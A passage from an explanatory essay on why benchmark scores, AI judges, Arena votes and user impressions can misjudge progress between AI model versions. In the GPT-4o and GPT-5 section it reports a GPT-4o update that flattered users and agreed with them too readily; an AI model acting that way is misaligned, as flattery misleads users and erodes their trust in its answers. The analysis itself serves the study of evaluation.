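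Few announcements contain enough detail for readers to notice such differences. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) noted that published scores alone made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 seem better than GPT-6 at programming and far better than Claude Fable 5.1. He did not believe this, and he complained that companies publish very little about the harness, prompts and tools behind their results. One remedy is for an outsider to run every model in the same setup, as the Center for AI Safety describes doing in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

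### How a score can understate a gain

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that the results no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), a study of 60 language-model benchmarks, found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often. Benchmarks lasted longer when experts selected the questions, but not when the questions were kept private. Turnover is fast, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists GPQA Diamond and the original Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions, as "legacy" evaluations on its method page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

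When a test is nearly saturated, a model may improve in ways the score doesn't show. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% and Opus 4.6 scored 83.7%, which Anthropic calls only a modest improvement. But Mythos Preview processed about a fifth as much text, using 226,000 tokens per task compared with 1.11 million for Opus 4.6.

Faulty tasks also make gains look smaller. If a fifth of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, a rise from 60% to 80% on the other tasks appears as a rise from 48% to 64%. SWE-bench Pro has this problem. OpenAI had recommended it as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and the best scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Most of the faults make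 a task too hard, for example because the description leaves out a requirement. Some make a task too easy, because the tests are so weak that an incomplete fix passes. For 9.4% of all the tasks, this was the fault OpenAI's reviewers reported most often, while its automated review put the figure at 4.1%.

These errors can offset each other, so a plausible total doesn't prove that the test is sound. The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole benchmark, which judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. A model working unaided should then score at most 76% to 85%. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% with its search routes open, which is above that range. Its 73.0% with the routes closed would mean that it solved between 86% and 96% of the solvable tasks. The original score was too high as a measure of unaided problem-solving, and the corrected one is probably too low.

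Tight limits on time or tokens can also make a model score below its ability. Terminal-Bench stops each task after a fixed time, which penalises models that reason for longer or run on slower servers. When Anthropic raised the limit to four hours and used the corrected tasks, Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1% and GPT-5.4's rose by 7 points. Anthropic made both changes at once, so the effect of each is unknown. It also found that a bug had limited some of its research tests to 200,000 tokens of context, even for models that can handle a million, and it had to rerun Opus 4.6.

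### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers combine benchmarks because single benchmarks saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Opus 4.7 scored one point above Opus 4.6, combines them using item response theory. Education researchers developed this method to compare students who sat different exams. Averaging the scores would not work because models are evaluated on different benchmarks, which vary in difficulty.

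Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how sharply scores rise as capability grows. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities at once by finding the values that best fit the known scores. Models tested on several benchmarks make it possible to compare the benchmarks' difficulty. If the same models do well on one benchmark and badly on another, the second must be harder, and a model tested only on the harder one can still be placed on the same scale. The original version by Ho and colleagues covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores for only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

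WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Because of its steeper slope, ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability better, but only within a narrow range. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, which have capabilities of 156 and 157, the formula gives an expected rise of less than two percentage points on either test.

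The formula also provides a more principled version of the failure-rate reading. Rearranged, it shows that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of the ratio of passes to failures. From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, that ratio rose from 4.2 to 7.1 on SWE-bench Verified and from 1.1 to 1.8 on SWE-bench Pro. Its natural logarithm rose by 0.52 on Verified and 0.45 on Pro. If the two benchmarks had equal slopes, the 6.8-point gain on Verified would represent slightly more improvement in capability than the 10.9-point gain on Pro.

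Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, when the index launched, a five-point gain roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. If that relation still held, the one-point difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 would correspond to tasks about 15% longer. However, Epoch AI publishes a 90% range of plausible values with each score, and a one-point difference can easily be smaller than that uncertainty.

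The index is least reliable for the newest and strongest models, which are the ones people most want to use it for. A benchmark gives little information about a model whose capability is far above the benchmark's difficulty. By the formula, models with capabilities of 165 and 175 should score 98.4% and 99.8% on ARC-AGI. That 10-point capability gap is half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, yet a few faulty questions could erase the 1.4-point difference in scores. For this reason, Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. When almost every model scores near zero on a benchmark, the scores give little information about its difficulty, which Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates. As new results arrive, a model's index value can change even if its own scores have not.

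Anthropic had this shortage with its own version of the index, which it uses to look for acceleration in AI progress. It had hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, but the majority were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the model's position had a wide margin of error. The company also found that choosing a different, equally reasonable set of benchmarks could raise or lower the result.

A single number can also hide uneven changes, such as the jump in chess puzzles solved by Opus 4.7. Ho and colleagues accept that capability is not one quantity, but they modeled it as one to see whether the simplest approach would work. It ranks AI models reasonably well when they are far apart in capability.

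### When the grader is an AI

Tests can check computer code automatically, but essays, reports and long answers need a judge, which is often another language model. Companies update judge models too. If the judge changes between testing the old model and testing the new one, the difference in their scores includes the effect of changing the judge.

In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve models scored 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1000. The twelve included five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the newer model was measurably stricter or more lenient than the older one on the same essays.

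| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched its essay marking from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen marks drop by 133 points for the same writing. Testers also could not correct for such changes in advance, since Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much stricter in the next. The common check of whether a judge agrees with human markers on which essays are better would not reveal the full problem. All twelve judges did about equally well on it, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average marks differed by up to 219 points.

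The audit covers essays and a single cloud platform, and a judge has less discretion when an answer is simply right or wrong. Updating the judge can still affect scores on such questions. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4, its judge for two tests of reading scientific figures, sometimes failed to give its verdict in the required format, which lowered the scores. It switched to Sonnet 4.6 and regraded the earlier models with the new judge. Otherwise, Mythos Preview's measured gain over those models would have included the effect of the better judge.

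Sunkavalli tested a safeguard that takes little effort, in which the old and new judges both score the same fixed set of essays. Twenty essays were usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but the 19-point change between the two Opus versions needed about a hundred. The old judge must still be available for this comparison. Partway through the study, the provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4, so the audit has no English results for it.

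## How small samples and rising standards shape impressions

A user's honest impression of a new model can be wrong because human judges, like AI judges after an update, can become stricter or more lenient over time. It can also be wrong because the user sees far fewer tasks in ordinary work than a benchmark contains.

### How many tasks an impression needs

Suppose a programmer's work resembles SWE-bench Verified, so that Opus 4.6 would succeed at 80.8% of the tasks and Opus 4.7 at 87.6%. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of tasks needed to detect a difference like this. If each version gets its own set of tasks and tries each one once, the formula becomes:

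n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and n is the number of tasks for each version. The 1.96 keeps the risk of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Both are conventional choices. With the two scores filled in, the formula gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.155 + 0.109) / 0.068² ≈ 448

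A programmer who gives the model ten tasks a day would need about nine working weeks with each version, but Opus 4.7's successor came out after six.

Most people form an opinion much sooner. If 10,000 programmers each tried 20 tasks on each version, about 2,070 would see the new version do worse, even though it is better, and about 1,500 would see a tie. About 1,730 would see the new version win by at least four tasks, an apparent gain of at least 20 points when the true gain is 6.8. A release can therefore produce thousands of sincere reports of a regression and nearly as many of a large improvement, even if everyone does the same kind of work and the product has no faults.

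Large gains take far fewer tasks to detect. By the same formula, about a dozen tasks would be enough to detect the 44-point gain that the security firm XBOW reported on its screen-reading test, so a first impression of a change that size is much more trustworthy.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, but twenty tasks from one software project may all depend on whether the model understands that project. Miller found that on one reading test, where many questions share a passage, the true margin of error was three times as large as the formula gave, so the test was only as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions.

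### Running the same tasks on both versions

Comparing two versions of a model takes fewer tasks if both do the same ones. The versions tend to succeed at the same easy tasks and fail at the same hard ones, so using the same tasks prevents either version from getting a harder set by chance. The standard test for such data uses only the tasks on which the two versions' results differ, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) explains.

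Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the formula for testing both versions on the same tasks. It subtracts 2ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] from the part in square brackets, where ρ is the correlation between the two versions' results. If ρ is 0.5, the programmer needs about 228 shared tasks instead of 448 separate ones for each version. With only 20 shared tasks, the better version does worse about 12% of the time, compared with 21% when each version gets 20 separate tasks.

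Testing both versions on the same questions helps less when item churn is high, because the results of versions that succeed at different tasks are less correlated. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that using shared questions typically cut the number needed by a factor of 2.15. Even so, 11 of the 40 pairs differed by too little for the benchmark to detect reliably. One of these pairs differed by 0.46 points, and detecting that gap reliably would have required about twice the 10,042 shared questions available.

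Repeating each task also helps. In Miller's example with 198 questions, making ten attempts per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gain from 13.2 points to 7.5. More attempts can't make up for a narrow choice of tasks, though.

### How Chatbot Arena collects votes

Pooling many people's judgements solves the problem of small samples. The best-known attempt is Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in spring 2023 and had collected over 3 million votes by the time of *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025). As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues explain in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes that one answer is better, that they tie, or that "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so each comparison is blind.

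The site asks for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to use a rating scale in the same way. It turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, ξ:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in Epoch AI's index, with the opponent's strength in place of the benchmark's difficulty.

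To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge some of the same pairs of answers, also blind, and check the facts. The voters agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90%. The extra disagreement came mostly from voters' mistakes and from factual errors they overlooked. Voters also respond to an answer's style, and many are probably hobbyists, so the ranking doesn't directly measure usefulness at work.

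### Harsher votes on unchanged models

In three of the four kinds of vote, voters compare the two answers with each other, but in a "both are bad" vote they compare them with their own standard for an acceptable answer. If that standard changes, the share of "both are bad" votes can change even when the models do not.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. (This Chen is not the one who studied GPT-4's drift.) They used only frozen models, meaning either dated versions that a company promises not to change, such as gpt-4-0314, or models whose trained networks anyone can download. They left out names that might point to a changing model and compared each of the 2,231 pairs of models only with itself at other times.

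In a simple acceptance-threshold model of a vote, the voter sees two answers of quality q_a and q_b and has a threshold, r, that an answer must reach to be acceptable. If neither answer reaches r, the voter chooses "both are bad". Otherwise, the voter picks the better one. For example, if the answers have qualities of 5 and 7, a voter with a threshold of 6 picks the second answer. A voter with a threshold of 8 chooses "both are bad", but would still say that the second is better.

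For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month and averaged 17.1% over the whole period. Votes that picked a winner fell by almost as much, while ties barely changed. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in both mid-to-late 2023 and February to August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

Voters' choices between the two answers were more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner had a trend of 0.00 points a month. Given the margin of error, it could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 points over the eight months studied, while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. In 2023, the stronger model's share dropped by as much as 9 points and then partly recovered. However, 92% of the votes in the study come from 2024, so the evidence for a stable ranking is mainly from that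 year.

These results help explain how users can miss a large improvement. An average model on Arena in August 2024 would be expected to score about 78% against an average model from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Yet voters rejected both answers about as often in the last month as in the first, with "both are bad" making up 20.6% of all votes, compared with 19.4%. Someone who compares their satisfaction with a new version to their remembered satisfaction with an old one can miss the gain in the same way.

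### Is it the voters?

A rise in "both are bad" votes could have other causes, such as harder prompts or a different group of voters. Chen, Zheng and Zhu repeated the analysis in 28 ways, and the share of these votes rose by 0.97 to 2.61 points a month in every one. The table shows some of these results, along with separate tests that follow individual voters.

| Votes included | Possible cause tested | Rise per month, in points |
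|---|---|---|
| All votes on frozen pairs | – | 1.71 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | Different people voting | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | Different people or different tastes | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | Experience on Arena | 1.25 |
| Easy English prompts with a single reply | Harder questions | 1.30 |
| Prompts that recur often | Different questions | 1.61, too uncertain to tell from zero |
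| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic versions only | Changes in how companies run the models | 1.41 |
| Models whose answer length stayed stable | Changes in how companies run the models | 1.16 |
| All votes, within periods between changes to the voting page | Changes to the website | 1.03 |

The tests that follow individual voters matter most for the claim that people become pickier. "Both are bad" votes rise even when each voter is compared only with their own earlier votes, so a changing mix of voters can't fully explain the increase. Such a change often lowers ratings of an unchanged product, because enthusiasts buy it first and more critical customers come later. Newcomers also arrived with higher standards. In August 2024, a first recorded vote on a given pair was 11.6 points more likely to be "both are bad" than one in May 2023.

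However, the data identify voters only by network address. A household or office may share one address, and one person may use several. Some of the change "within a voter" could therefore come from one colleague replacing another, and some "first" votes may come from regular visitors on a new connection.

A bigger weakness is that the records include a prompt's language, length and difficulty tags but not its text, so nobody can check whether people were asking the same questions. The closest substitute is an analysis of prompts that recur often, and it is the only one of the 28 analyses without a statistically clear rise. The rise hardly shrinks when Chen, Zheng and Zhu account for the recorded features, but these explain only 2% of the variation in votes. They calculate that unrecorded features could remove the rise completely only if a full description of the prompts explained about 23%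 of that variation, assuming that recorded and unrecorded features changed over time to a similar degree.

Something besides the voters also changed. The answers of one frozen model, llama-3-70b-instruct, grew about 6% longer each month, even after adjusting for the prompt's length and language and for the opposing model. Because the model itself was fixed, either the prompts or the settings it ran under must have changed. Only 8 of the 40 models the researchers checked passed their test for stable answer length. Among those 8, the estimated rise in voters' standards is smaller, at 1.16 points a month, but still clear. Voters' standards probably rose by roughly one to two points a month, and the lower end of that range is less vulnerable to other explanations.

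The records also end in August 2024, before the release of any model that people now use for long programming tasks. It is unknown whether standards kept rising as fast after that. The voters chose to visit a website for comparing chatbots, so standards may rise at a different rate among people who use one assistant at work.

### Correcting for the drift with frozen models

The rise was similar across models, so it can be removed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu took 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they estimated how harsh voters were each month using only pairs that did not include it, then subtracted that estimate from the votes on the model's own pairs.

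Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting worse, and the average decline across all 18 was 1.40 points a month. After the correction, the average was 0.19. A company that tracked complaints about each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of these unchanged models had declined.

The correction works whatever caused the drift, as long as the drift affects all the models about equally. So its success doesn't prove that the voters were the cause, since harder prompts across the whole site would also affect every model. But it does suggest that the models are unlikely to have developed 17 separate faults during the same months.

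### Why standards might rise

The researchers draw on two theories of judgement. In expectation-confirmation theory, which Richard Oliver set out in 1980 and others later applied to software, satisfaction depends on how a product compares with what the person expected. In studies of software, those expectations usually come from using the product itself. In adaptation-level theory, from the psychologist Harry Helson, people judge each new thing against a reference formed from everything similar they have experienced. Someone who has used a better assistant would then think less of an old one, even when trying it for the first time.

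The votes fit Helson's theory better, because newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote. The theory also allows for the stable ranking, because choosing between two answers on the same screen doesn't require a remembered standard.

We have no direct evidence that using better AI caused the change, though. The average strength of the models on Arena rose almost in a straight line, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that grew over the same months. Short-term effects could be tested because the site chose which models each visitor saw. Voters who had just seen a stronger model were no harsher in their next vote, which rules out a large immediate effect but not a gradual one.

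Voters could also have become harsher in two ways, by tolerating fewer flaws or by examining answers more closely and finding more of them. If people start noticing invented references that they used to miss, their complaints have become more accurate and the developer should fix the references. If they notice the same flaws as before but tolerate fewer of them, the complaints mainly reflect what people now expect.

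When Chiang and colleagues checked the votes, experts who looked up facts preferred the stronger model more often than ordinary voters did. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of its comparisons with a small Llama model among voters, and 87% and 89% with the two experts. If voters in 2024 had been checking answers more carefully, the stronger model's share should probably have risen, but it stayed flat. This is only weak evidence of a higher threshold, because the comparisons that still produced a winner may have been of a different kind by then.

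To settle the question, researchers could plant known errors in saved answers and show the same answers to different groups at different times. If later groups found more of the errors, they would be examining the answers more closely. If they found the same errors but rejected more answers, their threshold would be higher. Chen, Zheng and Zhu also suggest giving people stronger or weaker AI on similar tasks before they rate the same saved answers, which would test whether exposure to better AI is the cause.

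### Expecting help from AI

Expectations can also make people too generous, particularly about their own performance. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) had people solve two sets of 40 word puzzles. For one set, they falsely told participants that an AI was watching them through the webcam and adjusting the difficulty to help them. The 75 people in the analysis expected to solve about three more puzzles with the supposed AI, and afterwards they still rated their performance with it higher, although they had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with it and 60.8% without it. An earlier experiment by the same team, in which each person got only one description, had mixed results.

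In a similar experiment, Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*) had 64 people identify letters that appeared very briefly. Averaged over guesses before and after the task, participants estimated their accuracy at 71% with the fake AI and 65% without it. Their actual accuracy was 90.1% and 89.4%. Even people who had read that the system made users worse expected it to help. Some may have read that warning carelessly, because in a follow-up the gap in expected scores disappeared among people who first had to show that they understood it.

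The newest study found a more limited effect. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) gave 28 students an ordinary computer mouse and sometimes told them that AI was improving it. When they were told this, expected performance rose from 3.6 to about 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. After the task, standard questionnaires about effort and ease of use showed no clear benefit, and the students were no faster or more accurate. But in interviews, many described the "AI" mouse as smoother or faster. Online comments about a new model resemble those interviews more than the questionnaires, so they may be more likely to show this effect.

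These experiments show that people can rate themselves differently when they believe AI is helping them, but none compared a new AI model with an old one, and all the tasks were short and simple. METR's trial with programmers found a similar gap between how fast people felt they worked and how fast they actually did. A confident launch announcement plausibly has the same effect. High expectations can also lower ratings. Kosch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people who had read good reviews of an unenjoyable game rated it lower than others did. The same announcement could therefore exaggerate both praise and disappointment.

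Axios mentioned rising expectations as one possible explanation for the complaints about Claude in spring 2026. That may have been partly right, but Anthropic then found three real changes in its products. Complaints alone can't show whether a product has got worse or its users have become harder to please.

### Comparing versions fairly

The most useful precaution is to ask people whether the old or the new version's answer is better, instead of asking them to rate the new version alone. Both versions should do the same tasks, with their names hidden and their answers in random order, so that launch announcements and remembered standards don't bias the comparison.

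A comparison doesn't show whether the better answer is good enough to use, so people should also say whether each answer is acceptable. Their standards can change, so they need to recheck a fixed set of old answers as a reference. Suppose a team rejects 10% of the old version's answers in January. In June, it rejects 15% of the new version's answers to similar tasks and 18% of the saved January answers. The team has become stricter, because its rejection rate for the same January answers has risen by 8 points. By the June standard, the new version's rejection rate is 3 points lower than the old version's, though it would look like a decline if the team had not rechecked the January answers.

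Saved answers are a stricter reference than an old model that is still running, because the prompts stay the same too. The team should still keep the uncorrected 15%, because if its work now demands more than it did in January, that figure shows how often the new version falls short.

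## How tone, length and attachment shape impressions

Even in a blind comparison, voters see how each model writes, so a longer, tidier or friendlier answer can win their vote without being more correct. People disagree about whether such a vote is a mistake, because a clear or friendly answer may also be more useful.

### Taking length and formatting out of the votes

In August 2024, the small model GPT-4o-mini tied with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Chatbot Arena and stood ten places above Claude 3 Opus, which didn't match what people reported from using them. LMSYS, the group that then ran the site, suspected that voters were rewarding style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains its correction, called style control. Arena's ordinary formula depends only on the difference in strength between two models. Style control adds a term for each of four features of their answers, namely length and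 the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(ξ_A − ξ_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

Each z measures how much more of a feature A's answer has than B's. It starts as the difference divided by the sum, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a large gap (0.33) and 520 against 500 as a small one (0.02). LMSYS then rescales it to make the features comparable. Each γ is the weight voters give to the feature.

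A regression finds the model strengths and the weights that together best predict the votes. It can separate the two because the same pair of models is compared on many prompts, and the longer answer doesn't always come from the same model. If a model wins mainly when its answer is longer, the regression gives more weight to length and a lower strength to the model.

Length had a weight of 0.249, while lists, headers and bold text each had a weight of 0.031 or less. If the weights are per standard deviation, as is usual, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer would beat an equally strong opponent about 56% of the time. A model whose answer has one standard deviation more lists would win only 51% of the time.

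| Model | Rank from votes alone | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The correction moved the ranking towards what regular users had been saying about Claude. It may also go too far, because a model that explains its reasoning step by step writes longer and often more accurate answers, and the regression can attribute the resulting wins to length. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and said it wanted to run randomised trials.

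Tone matters less than raw win rates suggest. In April 2025, the same team, by then called LMArena (now Arena), had an AI model sort answers into five tones. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* reports that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure also reflects differences in length and in the models' strength. In the full regression, a very positive tone had about an eighth of the weight of length, and emojis had almost none. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones slightly more than half the time, which the team attributes to prompts such as "Roast me".

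### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The launch text, which Willison reproduced, cited an Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the site. Testers who used Maverick elsewhere reported much weaker results, and LMArena responded by publishing over 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons, in which its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emojis. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

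In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version of Llama 4 was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted in Meta's defence that no rule specifically forbade customised versions, and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, as saying that the results "were fudged a little bit", and reports that the team used different models for different benchmarks.

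Style control lowered the tuned version only from second to fifth place. Scores in that part of the ranking were close together, so the gap between fifth and 32nd may be smaller than it sounds. Still, adjusting for the number of words and headings seems to have removed only part of the tuning's effect. The tuned version may also have been better in substance. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the released version 15th among the 101 models Epoch tracked at the time, based on benchmarks instead of votes.

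### Choosing the best of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* counted 27 anonymous models that Meta tested on Chatbot Arena in the weeks before the launch, and 16 more on the separate leaderboard for images. The site published scores only for models that became public, so a company could test many versions and release the one that voters liked best. Several of the paper's authors work for Cohere, an AI company that competes on Chatbot Arena.

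Some of the advantage is luck. If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a margin of error of 20 points either way, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. To show this effect, the Cohere researchers entered two identical copies of one of their models, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can choose to publish only the higher score still benefits from the noise.

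The size of the benefit is disputed. In one passage, the paper reports that testing 10 versions adds about 100 points in a simulation, but in another it reports that testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena replied that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. That estimate is a better guide to the effect of luck because it accounts for how many votes each version receives.

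A model that gains an advantage by suiting voters' taste keeps it as new votes come in. LMArena considers it good that testing helps companies find their best model, but this assumes that the model voters prefer is also the best elsewhere. The Cohere team trained small models on different amounts of Arena data. Increasing the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had limited benefit on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that an AI judge, not human voters, scores ArenaHard.

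The site has since tightened its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Scores from anonymous testing count as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies may still test several versions.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5

A company can also misread its own users' approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, it had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the small group of users who tried it before the full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, which was a better warning than the aggregate ratings, but OpenAI released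 the update anyway.

OpenAI meant GPT-5, launched on 7 August, to flatter less. In the company's tests, on prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. GPT-5's answers were also about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5 scored 74.9% when it reasoned at length, compared with 30.8% for GPT-4o.

Many users were furious that OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT's menu without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer missed GPT-4o's "warmth and understanding" and said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Three days after GPT-5's launch, Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back. He wrote that people seemed more attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies, and that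 suddenly removing models they relied on had been a mistake.

The measured gains do not contradict this complaint, because none of those tests measured warmth or familiarity. Some users also had practical complaints, saying that GPT-5 had broken their working routines or that ChatGPT now sent their questions to weaker models. They had some grounds for this even apart from the router's failure on launch day. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 scored 52.8% on SWE-bench Verified, while OpenAI's older reasoning model o3 scored 69.1%. A programmer who had always chosen o3 could therefore get worse help from the newer model whenever the router picked the fast variant.

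People also get attached to models from companies other than OpenAI. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a funeral for Claude 3, which Anthropic had recently shut down. Familiarity may also affect votes between unnamed models. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies, and Arena now corrects for this. People may like a conversation to continue in the same style, or they may have chosen that company's model because they already liked its style.

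### Reddit posts before and after a release

The GPT-5 case could be an exception, so it helps to compare it with other releases. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums from October 2022 to December 2025. An AI model identified which companies and models each post mentioned. If a post mentioned only one, it also classified the writer's attitude as positive, neutral or negative. Its answers matched those of the majority of three human readers on 82% of 150 test posts.

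For each release, the researchers compared posts about the company over equal periods before and after. Around Anthropic's releases, the share of positive posts rose by an average of 3.0 percentage points and the share of negative posts fell by 4.4. Around OpenAI's, the positive share rose by 0.9 points and the negative share fell by 0.5. The researchers tested individual releases for statistical significance but not these averages, and the changes varied widely between releases.

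| Release | Positive posts, in points | Negative posts, in points | Topics that grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming and automation, mostly with Claude Code |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | Loss of GPT-4o, forced upgrades, declining performance |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, outages, Grok's human-like persona |
| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Outages and failed access, censorship, comparisons with rivals |

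Such a number may be a poor measure of a model's ability, as the reaction to DeepSeek R1 shows. Many posters admired its technical quality and price, but much of the anger came from people who could not get it to load. Rahimzadeh and colleagues attribute Claude 4's success to the fit between model and product. Claude Code became publicly available with Claude 4, so programmers could use the new abilities immediately. By contrast, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it demonstrated voice and video features that most users could not yet use. Posts about a gap between expectation and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase for any topic in the study.

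The explanation is plausible but hard to confirm. The researchers read 100 posts from topics that shrank after Claude 4 and 100 from topics that grew, and found 13 mentions of Claude Code in the first group and 64 in the second. But the growing topics were mostly about programming, which explains part of the difference. Claude 4 also followed a period of complaints about Claude 3.7 and the subscription price, so impressions could improve more easily.

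Over the longer term, negative posts about OpenAI rose from 27% to 46%, while those about Anthropic fell from 49% to 27%. Rising standards like those of Arena's voters can't explain both trends.

Reddit users are a poor sample of all users. The site's AI forums probably attract early adopters and technical people, and some posts may be AI-written. A release also changes who posts. Posts that mentioned only DeepSeek rose from 119 before R1 to 2,253 afterwards, so most of the later writers had probably not posted about it before. The study also used only posts about a single model, which excludes posts saying that GPT-5 was worse than GPT-4o. It is therefore better evidence of the mood around a company than of whether users thought one version was better than another.

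### Is a pleasant answer a better answer?

The online essay *A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025) argues that informal "vibe checks" of how clever a model feels are easy to game by giving the model a better personality. Ruthenis guesses that a better personality was the main reason people loved an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, and that it made an early-2025 update to GPT-4o feel smarter. Knowledgeable readers may also give a model credit for their own thinking, because when an answer is vague, they pick the sensible interpretation and attribute it to the model.

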